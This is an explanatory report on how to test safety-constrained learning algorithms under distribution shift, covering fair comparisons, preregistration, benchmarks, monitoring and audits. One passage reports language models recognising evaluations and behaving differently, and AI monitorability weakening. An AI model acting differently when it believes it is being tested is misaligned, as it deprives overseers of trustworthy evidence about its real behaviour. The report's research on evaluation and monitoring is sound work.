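The proof shows only that, for an action fixed in advance, the probability that the filter allows it and it is unsafe is at most α. But the filter compares many actions, so the chance that it allows at least one unsafe action can be higher, as in a search over many models. Unlike the filter in the proof, the one used in the experiments makes risky actions less likely without ruling them out, and it pauses its forecast checks when blood sugar is between 60 and 80.

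The experiments do not test the assumption about forecast errors. The model's average error over two hours was about 2.8 mg/dL, but an average is weak evidence of how often errors exceed 10 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the forecasts unreliable. A direct test would measure how often the forecast for the chosen action was more than 10 mg/dL too high for each unseen patient, and compare that frequency with α.

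## Comparing methods fairly and reporting the whole experiment

Researchers who invent a method usually also design its first test. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) surveyed two biostatistics journals and examined 115 articles that tested methods on simulated or real data. Of these, 106 tested a method proposed in the same article. Such a test can favour the new method even when the researchers are honest.

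### How a comparison can favour its author

The choice of simulated shift matters most. A method built for changes in group proportions will look good if nothing else changes in the tests. The first experiments on Shifty, a method of this kind, changed only those proportions and compared it with methods that assume either unchanged data or a covariate shift. A test that changed the inputs within each group might have ranked the methods differently.

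The choice of measure can have the same effect. Taturyan and colleagues built their own method, STABLE, to track a target rate of positive predictions, and they scored methods partly by how far each model's overall rate was from that target. They also chose one of STABLE's settings to minimize this distance on validation data, while Shifty ran with a single description of the shift, so STABLE's better score was to be expected. They report all this openly, and other parts of the comparison are careful. They tried the same fairness limits on STABLE and the main competing methods, and tuned STABLE on data they did not use for the final results. They also tested a version of STABLE with the same component models but a different objective, to see how much the objective contributed.

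Using different model types or optimisers can also distort a comparison, the problem Buchner and colleagues raised about Shifty. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) avoids this by running the same classifiers, at the same default settings, with and without a fairness adjustment. Default settings may suit one algorithm better than another, so when comparing different algorithms, it is fairer to give each the same number of tuning attempts on the same data.

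Seemingly minor choices in data preparation can change how methods compare. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) prepared one banking dataset in several ways and ranked the same models on each version. Rankings by predictive performance were stable, but rankings by equalized odds had an average correlation of only 0.04 between versions, so the fairest model in one could be among the least fair in another. A researcher who tries several versions before settling on one can therefore determine which model ranks as fairest, perhaps without noticing.

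Failure rates are especially sensitive to the choice of limit. Suppose a competing method's models almost always have a gap of 0.101 between groups, and the new method's models almost always have a gap of 0.099. With a limit of 0.10, the competing method fails nearly every time and the new method almost never does, but with a limit of 0.11, neither fails.

### A useless method that looked superior

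Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, showed how much such choices can affect a comparison. They invented a prediction method, AINET, that they expected to have no advantage. AINET modifies the elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the influence of less useful variables, by using a random forest to decide how strongly to shrink each one.

They first registered a plan to compare AINET fairly with logistic regression, a random forest, the ordinary elastic net and an existing variant called the adaptive elastic net. The plan set out 128 scenarios resembling medical prediction problems, with 100 to 5,000 people in each training set. They judged each model on 10,000 new cases by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. AINET performed almost identically to the ordinary elastic net and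 no better than logistic regression.

Then they changed the study in three steps:

1. They altered the data so that only a few variables mattered and one effect was non-linear. AINET now beat logistic regression when there were also few events per variable, meaning few people with the outcome for each variable in the model.
2. They removed the ordinary elastic net, which was still about as good as AINET. The excuse could be that the remaining rivals already included a simple method, a flexible one and one about as flexible as AINET. That last one was the adaptive elastic net, the only rival AINET had consistently beaten in the registered results they plotted.
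3. They reported only the scenarios with few events per variable. A researcher could justify this by the need to keep an article short, or by describing AINET as a method for such data.

AINET now appeared better than every remaining method, although all the results were real. A reader of the final version could not have known about the omitted method or scenarios. Pawel and colleagues stress that researchers rarely do this with bad intentions, because people are good at justifying choices that give the results they hope for.

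The same steps would work in a shift test. A researcher could try ten kinds of shift and keep the three that suit the new method, drop the strongest competing method, and plot only the training-set sizes at which the other methods fail.

### What a favourable test can establish

A simulation that satisfies a method's assumptions is still the right way to check its theorem, because failures under other shifts cannot refute the theorem. Morris and colleagues distinguish studies that show a method can work from studies that try to break it, and consider both useful. In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2026) want to separate the invention of methods from the design of tests, but they too accept that inventors need early simulations to check that a new method works at all.

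A claim that one method is better than others needs more evidence. The test has to include shifts that the competing methods were built for and some that suit none of the methods. It also has to include the strongest available competitors, and all methods need the same information about deployment and the same tuning effort. Every method should run on the same training sets, so that an unusual sample affects them all. The measures have to cover what each method is designed to achieve.

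Even then, Lange and colleagues would call a comparison by a method's inventors provisional. The inventors know their own method best and want it to succeed. They may also have developed it on the datasets they later use to test it, so that it suits those datasets unusually well.

One remedy is to test each method under the other's evaluation as well as its own. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) took pairs of new methods for the same task, repeated each method's published evaluation, and then evaluated each method using the data, competing methods and criteria from the other's article. For Shifty and STABLE, this would mean counting how often STABLE exceeds a fairness limit in Shifty's experiments, with δ = 0.05, and scoring Shifty in STABLE's experiments.

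### Planning the test with ADEMP

Morris and colleagues divide the plan for a simulation study into five parts: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures (ADEMP). An estimand is the true quantity that a method tries to estimate. The table applies the scheme to an invented test of a model that predicts whether students will reach a GPA of 3.0.

| Part | What the tester has to state | In the example |
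|---|---|---|
| Aims | Which claims the test is meant to check | Check the guarantee inside Q, see what happens outside it, and compare three algorithms |
| Data-generating mechanisms | Where the data come from and which factors vary | Draw 5,000 students from a population of 50,000. The north has 20% of students in training and 20% to 60% in deployment |
| Estimands | The true quantity that makes a model safe or unsafe | The gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions in deployment, minus 0.10 |
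| Methods | Each algorithm, with its model type, tuning and information about the shift | All three fit the same type of classifier and get the same number of tuning attempts |
| Performance measures | What the tester will calculate, and how precisely | Failure rate, solution rate, unsafe share of returned models and accuracy, from 1,000 trials |

The third part needs some adapting, because a safety algorithm both estimates g and decides whether to return a model. Morris and colleagues allow for studies of hypothesis tests, which are a closer match. The algorithm tests the hypothesis that the candidate model is unsafe, and returns the model only if the test rejects that hypothesis. A failure is then a false rejection, and δ is the highest allowed rate of false rejections. The share of safe candidates that the algorithm returns corresponds to the test's power.

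Morris and colleagues recommend varying factors together where possible. A safety test may be reliable when a group is rare but the training set is large, or when the training set is small but groups are equally common, yet can become unreliable when the training set is small and a group is rare. Testing six training-set sizes under five shifts takes 30 settings. If that is too many, the tester can vary one factor at a time, predict the result for the smallest training set under the largest shift, and then run that setting to check the prediction. *Tidy simulation* (2025) recommends listing all the factors in a table, because readers need them to interpret the results.

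Of the 100 articles with simulation studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed, 93 did not mention the Monte Carlo standard errors of their results. Without these, readers can mistake chance for a real difference. Suppose one algorithm fails in one of 25 trials and another fails in three of 25, giving failure rates of 4% and 12%. If the algorithms were equally safe, four failures would still split at least this unevenly about 60% of the time.

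### Registering the plan

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before running the study. For a shift test, the plan would specify Q, the constraint, δ, the shifts, the number of trials, the competing methods and how each is tuned, and how to count trials that crash. Lange and colleagues would also have researchers state their stake in each method and list any simulations they had already run.

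Pawel and colleagues suggest running a small pilot first, publishing a dated amendment whenever the study plan changes, and hiding the names of the methods until the analysis is ready. The main study needs a different random seed from the pilot, since reusing the seed would reproduce some of the pilot data.

Registration is weaker protection in simulation studies than in medicine. A researcher can run a simulation overnight, find the shifts that suit the new method and then register a plan to test those, whereas nobody can secretly run a large clinical trial before registering it. Pawel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say it is unclear whether registration will work as well for simulations as in other fields. An independent person could choose the seed after registration, which would prevent the researcher from picking a lucky seed but not from picking favourable shifts, because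 the advantage from those shifts would appear with any seed.

### Living synthetic benchmarks

Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe first proposed living synthetic benchmarks in 2025. Researchers in a field would collect its existing methods, simulated datasets and performance measures in one public place. Anyone with a new method would run it on the stored datasets and add the results, and anyone with a new way of generating data would run the existing methods on the new data. Inventors would no longer choose the test for their own method, and nobody would have to rerun every competing method.

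Their prototype covers methods that correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results more often than null ones. It contains four sets of simulations from earlier studies. One recent method, p-uniform*, did about as well as similar methods on two of the sets but behaved erratically on the other two, so researchers who used only the first two would have missed the problem. František Bartoš discloses that he helped create one of the competing methods, but other researchers designed all the simulated data.

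Bartoš and colleagues note that developers may tune their methods to score well on a benchmark, and that a benchmark's conclusions apply only to the scenarios it contains. They also warn against rankings based on average scores. A safety benchmark would need to report results for each shift separately. It would need to keep some training sets secret, because a developer could otherwise adjust an algorithm until it passed on every stored set. Each developer would also have to declare Q before seeing the deployment distributions.

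### A model results table

The numbers below are invented and continue the student example, with δ = 0.05 and 1,000 trials. The declared set Q lets the north's share of students range from 20% to 40%, a total variation distance of up to 0.20 from training. In the last deployment, the north's share is 60%, a distance of 0.40. For each model, the tester calculated g over the whole population and searched Q in steps of one percentage point for the worst share. The ranges in brackets are 90% exact intervals. Accuracy is the average over returned models, with a standard error of at most 0.1 percentage points.

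| Algorithm | North's share | Models returned | Failures | Failure rate | Unsafe share of returned models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Seldonian | 20% (no shift) | 900 | 20 | 2.0% (1.3–2.9) | 2.2% (1.5–3.2) | 78.1% |
| Ordinary Seldonian | Worst in Q | 900 | 414 | 41.4% (38.8–44.0) | 46.0% (43.2–48.8) | 76.4% |
| Ordinary Seldonian | 60% (outside Q) | 900 | 720 | 72.0% (69.6–74.3) | 80.0% (77.7–82.2) | 74.9% |
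| Shift-aware Seldonian | 20% (no shift) | 400 | 2 | 0.2% (0.0–0.6) | 0.5% (0.1–1.6) | 75.0% |
| Shift-aware Seldonian | Worst in Q | 400 | 28 | 2.8% (2.0–3.8) | 7.0% (5.0–9.5) | 74.2% |
| Shift-aware Seldonian | 60% (outside Q) | 400 | 102 | 10.2% (8.7–11.9) | 25.5% (21.9–29.3) | 73.3% |
| Reweighted, no guarantee | 20% (no shift) | 1,000 | 45 | 4.5% (3.5–5.7) | 4.5% (3.5–5.7) | 77.3% |
| Reweighted, no guarantee | Worst in Q | 1,000 | 121 | 12.1% (10.4–13.9) | 12.1% (10.4–13.9) | 76.5% |
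| Reweighted, no guarantee | 60% (outside Q) | 1,000 | 330 | 33.0% (30.5–35.5) | 33.0% (30.5–35.5) | 75.6% |

The ordinary Seldonian algorithm is the control. It satisfies its guarantee without a shift but fails in 41.4% of trials inside Q, so the shift is severe enough to test the shift-aware algorithm. The shift-aware algorithm fails in 2.8% of trials inside Q. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3.8%, which is below δ and supports its guarantee for this population and training-set size.

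However, it returns a model in only 40% of trials. Of those models, 7.0% are unsafe somewhere in Q, which is consistent with the guarantee. At 60%, where the guarantee no longer applies, its failure rate is 10.2%, about twice δ.

The reweighted algorithm fails more than four times as often inside Q, but it always returns a model, and its models are 2.3 percentage points more accurate. But the accuracy figures cover different trials, because the shift-aware algorithm's average leaves out the 600 trials in which it found no solution. Bartoš and colleagues warn that leaving out a method's unanswered cases can make it look better than it is if those cases were the hardest. They suggest also reporting results with a simpler method used for those cases. If the university's existing rule is 70% accurate and stays in use whenever the shift-aware algorithm finds no solution, overall accuracy inside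 Q is 0.4 × 74.2% + 0.6 × 70% = 71.7%.

These results would show that the shift-aware algorithm returned unsafe models less often, but not that it was better overall. With a stricter limit, such as a gap of 0.08, the reweighted algorithm might also fail less often while remaining more accurate. A fair comparison would include several such limits.

### What to report

Readers can check a shift test if the published account gives:

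- the declared set Q, and which of the tested shifts lie inside it;
- every shift tested, with its size and the formula for that size;
- δ, and whether it applies to each constraint or to all of them together;
- the number of trials and the size of the training sets;
- failures as counts, with intervals;
- the failure rate over all trials and the unsafe share of returned models;
- the solution rate, and the number of trials that crashed;
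- accuracy before and after the shift;
- how the tester calculated the ground truth, including the search for the worst shift;
- how the tester tuned each method, on which data and with how many attempts;
- the registered plan, if there is one, and every later change;
- the code, software versions, random seeds and raw results.

Setting one random seed may not make results repeatable. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, identical runs gave different results even though all three classifiers had fixed seeds, because the fairness adjustment used a separate seed that nobody had set.

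Gasparini, Morris and Crowther (2019), in *INTEREST*, describe a convenient format for raw results, with one row for each combination of trial, setting and method. Their free tool reads files in this format and calculates common performance measures and their Monte Carlo errors. In a shift test, each row would record whether the algorithm returned a model, the model's true g and its accuracy. Readers could then apply a different limit, or compare two algorithms on only the trials in which both returned a model.

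## What a simulated shift can and cannot show about deployment

Suppose an algorithm's failure rate stays below δ in every simulated deployment. To conclude that the system is safe to deploy, the tester also has to assume that:

- the size of the real shift is within the range that Q allows;
- only the part of the distribution that the tester modelled will change;
- g, as people measure it in use, still captures the harm that the user wants to limit;
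- the deployed model does not change the data it will meet;
- the system behaves in use as it did in the tests.

More trials do not make any of these assumptions more likely to hold. If a university thinks there is a 20% chance that at least one is false, that chance adds to δ. Even if further trials showed that the algorithm almost never fails in simulation, the total risk of deploying an unsafe model could still be about 20%.

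Records of past changes can help users set the range, but it is harder to know whether only the modelled part will change. In the grade example, where the user declares that group B will make up at most 30% of students, the worst error rate in Q is 9.5%, under a limit of 10%. If stricter marking also raises the error rate in group A from 5% to 7%, the overall rate when group B makes up 30% of students becomes 10.9%, and the model is unsafe even though group B's share stayed within its declared range.

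### How often outcomes shift

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models on census or traffic records from one place or period and tested them on another. They measured how much of the loss of accuracy came from covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs, and how much came from outcome shift, a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. To separate the two, they compared errors on both datasets over a shared mix of inputs, weighting each input in proportion to pq/(p + q), where p and q are its probabilities in the two datasets. For example, an input that makes up 10% of both gets more than five times the weight of one that makes up 10% of one and 1% of the other. Because the mix of inputs is the same, any remaining difference in error must come from outcome shift.

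The table gives their main examples. The last column shows how well a model's accuracy before the shift predicted its accuracy afterwards, across thousands of model settings (1 would be perfect prediction).

| Task and change | Loss of accuracy | Share of loss from outcome shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
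| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people (simulated) | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift by sampling Californians so that 80% were young in training and 80% were older in deployment. Age is one of the inputs, so sampling by age cannot change the outcomes that go with a given input, and the 0% follows from the design. Accuracy fell as much as in several natural shifts. Picking the model that was most accurate before the shift would still have worked well here, but it would have been almost useless between California and Oregon.

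In the main analysis, outcome shift caused more than half of the loss in 87% of 169 pairs of datasets where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, though the introduction gives the figure as 80%. This result covers only shifts that did serious damage. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, an expanded version from 2025 by Wang, Liu and colleagues, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and outcome shifts are still the most common kind.

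These results qualify the advice that a model moved to another US state mainly needs tests with covariate shift. Chen and colleagues found support for that advice in census records, but they compared the states' inputs and incomes separately, which cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to income. Two states can have equally educated populations and the same share of high earners even if education raises income much more in one than in the other.

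Some popular datasets also make outcome shift look rarer than it is. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the white men in the Adult data and tested it on the women of other races. It did almost as well as a model trained on those women, and similar splits in four other datasets gave the same result. Someone who splits Adult by sex and race to get a natural shift will therefore see little outcome shift.

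Studies measure and describe natural shifts differently. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of outcome shift fails when some inputs occur in only one dataset, because the other has no outcomes to compare them with. The shared mix that Liu and colleagues use avoids this problem by leaving such inputs out. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) finds a steady linear relationship between accuracy before and after a shift, and larger losses where the frequency of outcomes changed more. The collections contain different tasks, so whether models keep their ranking after a shift may depend on the task. None of these studies measures how often an algorithm breaks a safety limit.

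### Whether changed inputs warn of changed outcomes

Outcome shifts would be easier to plan for if their size were related to the size of the covariate shift, which a user can measure before deployment. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) looked for such a relationship in *Beyond Reweighting*, using data on 680 studies at 65 sites from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments.

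Jin and colleagues predicted each site's result from another site's result, after adjusting for recorded characteristics such as age, gender and education. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the real result less than 95% of the time. Some adjusted intervals did worse than intervals that assumed no shift, because the adjustment understated the remaining uncertainty. They also cite a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

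Next, they compared the strength of the two kinds of shift. For covariate shift, they divided the change in each input's mean by that input's standard deviation and took the root mean square across inputs. For outcome shift, they took the average gap between the outcomes at the new site and what the inputs predicted, and divided it by the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the inputs didn't explain at the old site. The covariate measure was larger for most pairs of sites.

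Suppose the means of three inputs to a grade predictor change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 standard deviations. The covariate measure is √((0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04)/3), or about 0.17. If the unexplained part of students' grades has a standard deviation of 0.8 grade points, the pattern suggests that average grades will differ from the predicted ones by no more than about 0.17 × 0.8, or 0.14 points.

An outcome shift can be the weaker of the two on this scale and still cause most of the harm. If the inputs explain little, the predicted results might have a standard deviation of 0.2, while the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 1. A covariate shift of strength 0.3 then moves the average result by 0.06, and an outcome shift of strength 0.2 moves it by 0.2. This is one way the pattern could be compatible with the large losses that Liu and colleagues attribute to outcome shifts.

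Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, unplanned differences disturb recorded and unrecorded characteristics alike. They limit the model to settings like these projects, where every site tried to follow the same procedure. They say it may fail if, for example, recruitment switches from students to middle-aged people. A university that opens to a new region, or a hospital that adds a clinic for older patients, makes this kind of deliberate change. In such cases, a small change in the inputs is not good evidence that outcomes have changed little.

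### Synthetic and natural changes to images

The largest comparison of synthetic and natural shifts is *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions altered existing images, for instance by adding noise, blur or fog, or making tiny changes chosen to fool a model (adversarial attacks). The natural conditions used unaltered images from new sources, such as video frames and ImageNetV2, a new test set collected to replicate the original.

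A model that does better on the original images usually does better on new ones too. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve to 78 standard models and defined:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy expected from the original images

For example, if models with 80% accuracy on the original images typically get 69% on the new ones, a model that gets 71% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

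Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as blur or changes in brightness, was a better predictor than average robustness across many, but models trained on blurred or brightened images were still not much more robust to new datasets.

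There were exceptions. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks were more robust than expected to small changes between neighbouring video frames, by 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But on average they were less accurate on the shifted frames than comparable ordinary models. Training on much larger and more varied datasets helped more often, but not always.

This evidence shows that success against one kind of simulated change can be very weak evidence of success against another, even when the simulation looks demanding. It doesn't show that a tested safety guarantee will fail in use, because it concerns accuracy, and altering pixels differs from reweighting real records. Wang and colleagues found something similar in tabular data. Methods designed to withstand every distribution within a chosen set did no better under natural shifts than ordinary methods, and the type of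 model and its settings mattered more than the set or its size.

### Why unlabelled data can miss a shift

Once a model is in use, its inputs arrive immediately, but the outcomes may take months. Inputs can therefore be monitored sooner, but stable inputs do not show that the model is still safe. Suppose half of all students have high exam scores and half have low ones, and a model predicts a GPA of at least 3.0 for the high scorers only. If professors then begin to mark more strictly, some high scorers may fall below 3.0 even though the distribution of exam scores has not changed.

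| | High scorers who reach 3.0 | Low scorers who reach 3.0 | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| After | 75% | 5% | 15% |

The model is now unsafe under a 10% limit. But half of the students still have high scores, and the model still makes favourable predictions for half of them. The unlabelled data have exactly the same distribution before and after the change, so a monitor that relies on them is equally likely to raise an alarm in either case, however many records it has. If it gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary years, it also has a 5% chance of raising an alarm in the first year of stricter marking.

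Methods that judge safety from inputs alone have to assume that something about the link between inputs and safety stays fixed. Zheng and colleagues, whose alarm for physical systems uses only the operating conditions, assume that the same conditions always lead to the same behaviour. They also assume that the compressed form of the conditions that the method learns keeps the same distribution among stable cases and among unstable ones. When they deliberately broke this second assumption, the method still made correct decisions as long as the violation was smaller than the system's safety margin. But if a worn component changed how the system responds, familiar conditions could make it unstable, and the alarm could not detect this from the conditions alone.

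### When use changes the measurements or the data

In a simulation, the tester calculates g from true outcomes. In deployment, only recorded outcomes are available, and the model's decisions can affect which ones get recorded. Suppose a tumour classifier misses 0.3% of malignant tumours, and doctors do not biopsy patients whom it clears. If only a third of the missed tumours are ever diagnosed, the hospital will calculate a miss rate of about 0.1%, which appears to meet a 0.1% limit.

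Even accurate records cover only the harm that g describes. Manoharan's screening method for power grids uses a full power-flow calculation as ground truth and counts an outage as a violation only if it overloads a line. The guarantee does not cover voltage problems, so a network could satisfy every certificate and still have them. HC-RLHF's guarantee similarly depends on its learned harmfulness score.

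A deployed model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of students will miss a GPA of 3.0. It is correct for 90% of those students, and its overall error rate is 8%. The university then offers tutoring to the students predicted to miss 3.0, and a third of those who would have missed it now reach it. The model's predictions for these students, who make up 9% of the total, are now wrong, so its error rate rises to 17%. The model is now unsafe by the university's 10% limit, even though the tutoring helped the students. If the university retrains the model on the new records, it may learn that such students do not need help.

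Each retraining also adds to the risk of an unsafe model, because δ applies to only one run of the algorithm. With δ = 0.05 and a new model every month, the chance of at least one unsafe model in a year could be as high as 46% if the runs are independent, and 60% if they are not.

A tester can build people's reactions to a model into a simulator, for example by making simulated loan applicants change their behaviour when the lender changes its rule. The simulated failure rate then depends on a guess about how people react. The tester can't confirm the guess with records from before deployment, because nobody was reacting to the model yet.

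### When the system behaves differently in use

A grade predictor gives the same answer to the same input whether or not anyone is testing it. If it behaves differently in use, the cause is usually something ordinary, such as a newer software version, a field one campus leaves blank, or staff who overrule some predictions. Running the final software on a few stored cases catches some of these problems.

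Language models can also recognise a test and act on that. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which leading models could tell evaluations from real use. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs of test awareness that were connected to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In a forum post on these figures, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Monitoring a system after release could help to fill this gap, but UK AISI, a British government research body, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this is getting harder too. It reports from its pre-deployment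 tests that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. Good behaviour on simulated prompts is therefore weak evidence about behaviour on real ones unless the evaluator can show that the model acts alike in both. Bad behaviour deserves more weight, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to take it seriously even when a model's reasoning treats the people involved as simulated.

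### Failures too rare to test for

Tests of Seldonian algorithms usually set δ at 0.05 or 0.1, which a few hundred trials can check, but some systems need far smaller failure probabilities. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software for uses such as flight control, where the requirement may be about one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the software, or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

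Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, all three fail together on one input in a billion. But if some inputs are difficult for all three programs, and they fail together on one input in 10,000, the combined system fails 100,000 times as often as calculated. Showing independence to the necessary precision would take as much testing as before.

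Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a system has run for some period without failing, such as ten years, and little else is known about it, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about one half.

Fast simulations can show that δ is below one in a million, but only for the simulated population. This takes about three million trials without a failure. At three minutes per run, as for Shifty on the Adult data, that is 17 years on one computer but about six days on a thousand. Nobody can be sure to one part in a million that the simulation includes every relevant change, so almost all the remaining risk in deployment would come from the simulation's assumptions.

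The same problem arises when g involves a rare harm, even if δ is modest. To show with 95% confidence that one particular model harms fewer than one patient in 100,000, a hospital needs about 300,000 patients with known outcomes and no harms among them.

### What simulation does well

A simulated test is much better at revealing an unsafe algorithm than at proving one safe. If the failure rate is clearly above δ on even one distribution in Q, the guarantee is false, however unlikely that distribution is in practice. Finding such a distribution in simulation takes only computing time, and the unsafe models affect no one.

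The same faults would be hard to detect in real use, because a university trains one model and sees one set of outcomes. If a coding error raised the algorithm's failure rate to 45%, the university would still have a 55% chance of getting a safe model and noticing nothing. A short simulation would almost certainly reveal the error.

Once testing has found the breakdown point, users know what to monitor. If tests show that a model becomes unsafe when group B makes up more than a third of students, the admissions office can check the group's share on the day term starts, long before the first grades arrive. The threshold holds only while error rates within the groups stay the same.

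Simulation also lets testers study situations that would be dangerous to create. The diabetes experiments showed, without putting anyone at risk, that policies tuned to one patient were unsafe for others. Testers can also simulate rare events far more often than they occur. Suppose a missed meal followed by hard exercise happens on one day in 10,000, and an insulin policy causes dangerously low blood sugar on 2% of such days. A tester who simulates ordinary days will see this failure about once in 500,000 days. One who simulates 1,000 days with a missed meal and hard exercise will see about 20 failures, and can multiply that 2% failure rate by one in 10,000 to get an overall rate of two per million days. The one-in-10,000 figure has to come from real records, though, and the calculation leaves out every danger the tester did not think of.

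### Evidence from real data and real use

The easiest way to go beyond simulation is to use shifts that have already happened. A tester can train on older records and evaluate on newer ones, or train on all hospitals but one and evaluate on the one left out. Inputs, outcomes and recording habits then change together, as they would in deployment. This evidence is limited by the number of separate shifts. If an algorithm returns a safe model for each of 20 hospitals, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing at the next one is still 14%. Even that bound assumes that the next hospital is like a random draw from the same group and that the 20 results are independent. They are not fully independent when the tester leaves out one hospital at a time, because the training sets overlap heavily. Adding a million patients at the same 20 hospitals would make each result more precise but would not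 lower the bound.

Before release, the user can collect some labelled data at the new site, and Liu and colleagues suggest a way to choose whose data to collect. They fitted one income model to Californian records and another to records from Puerto Rico, weighting both towards inputs that occur in both places. They then used a small decision tree to find the people on whom the two models disagreed most, who were college graduates in business, management and educational jobs. Collecting more records from such a group can help to repair a model, and they report that even a small amount of data from the new site can help a lot. But a sample chosen this way cannot give the overall error rate by itself, because it leaves out everybody else.

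Staged release exposes a few people to a new model first. A lender might let the model decide 1% of 100,000 applications and compare the results with its existing practice. If none of those 1,000 decisions causes a serious error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 0.3%, which still allows about 300 serious errors at full scale. Random assignment matters because branches that volunteer for a trial may have unusual customers. Even a well-run trial can miss changes in behavior that begin only when many people know about the model.

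Random audits of deployed decisions give the strongest evidence about the present, because nobody has to model the shift. The user has to fix how the system scores cases, and the order in which to test thresholds, before drawing the sample. For a guardrail with a true error rate of 5% and a limit of 10%, Priye and colleagues calculate how many labelled cases are needed for an 80% chance of certifying each group:

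| Groups certified together | Labelled cases per group | Labelled cases in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

The cost per group rises slowly, but the total soon becomes unaffordable if a person has to label every case. Audits also need true outcomes, and some are never observed. For example, a lender cannot learn whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

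An audit's certificate covers only the control period its sample came from, so Manoharan's method draws a new sample every period. Each certificate has up to a 10% chance of being wrong, so ten wrong certificates over 100 periods would be consistent with the guarantee. The certified limit also applies to the sampled and unchecked outages together, so the overload rate among the unchecked ones can be higher than the limit. If the operator has already checked a tenth of the outages below the threshold and found no overloads, a 15% limit on the whole set allows up to 16.7% of the rest to cause overloads.

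Between audits, a user can monitor inputs and group shares with very little effort. This works well for the shifts that Shifty covers, because the user doesn't need outcome data to see that a group's share has left its declared range. Where changes are small and unplanned, the pattern that Jin and colleagues found is a reason to order an early audit when the inputs shift. Stable inputs are not a reason to skip an audit, as the stricter marking shows. Monitoring with labels can also miss changes, as the guardrail's monitor usually did.

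An alarm also has to lead to a response, usually a return to the old practice, as when the algorithm returns No Solution Found. The user has to decide before release which audit result will trigger that response, and keep the old practice in working order in case it is needed.
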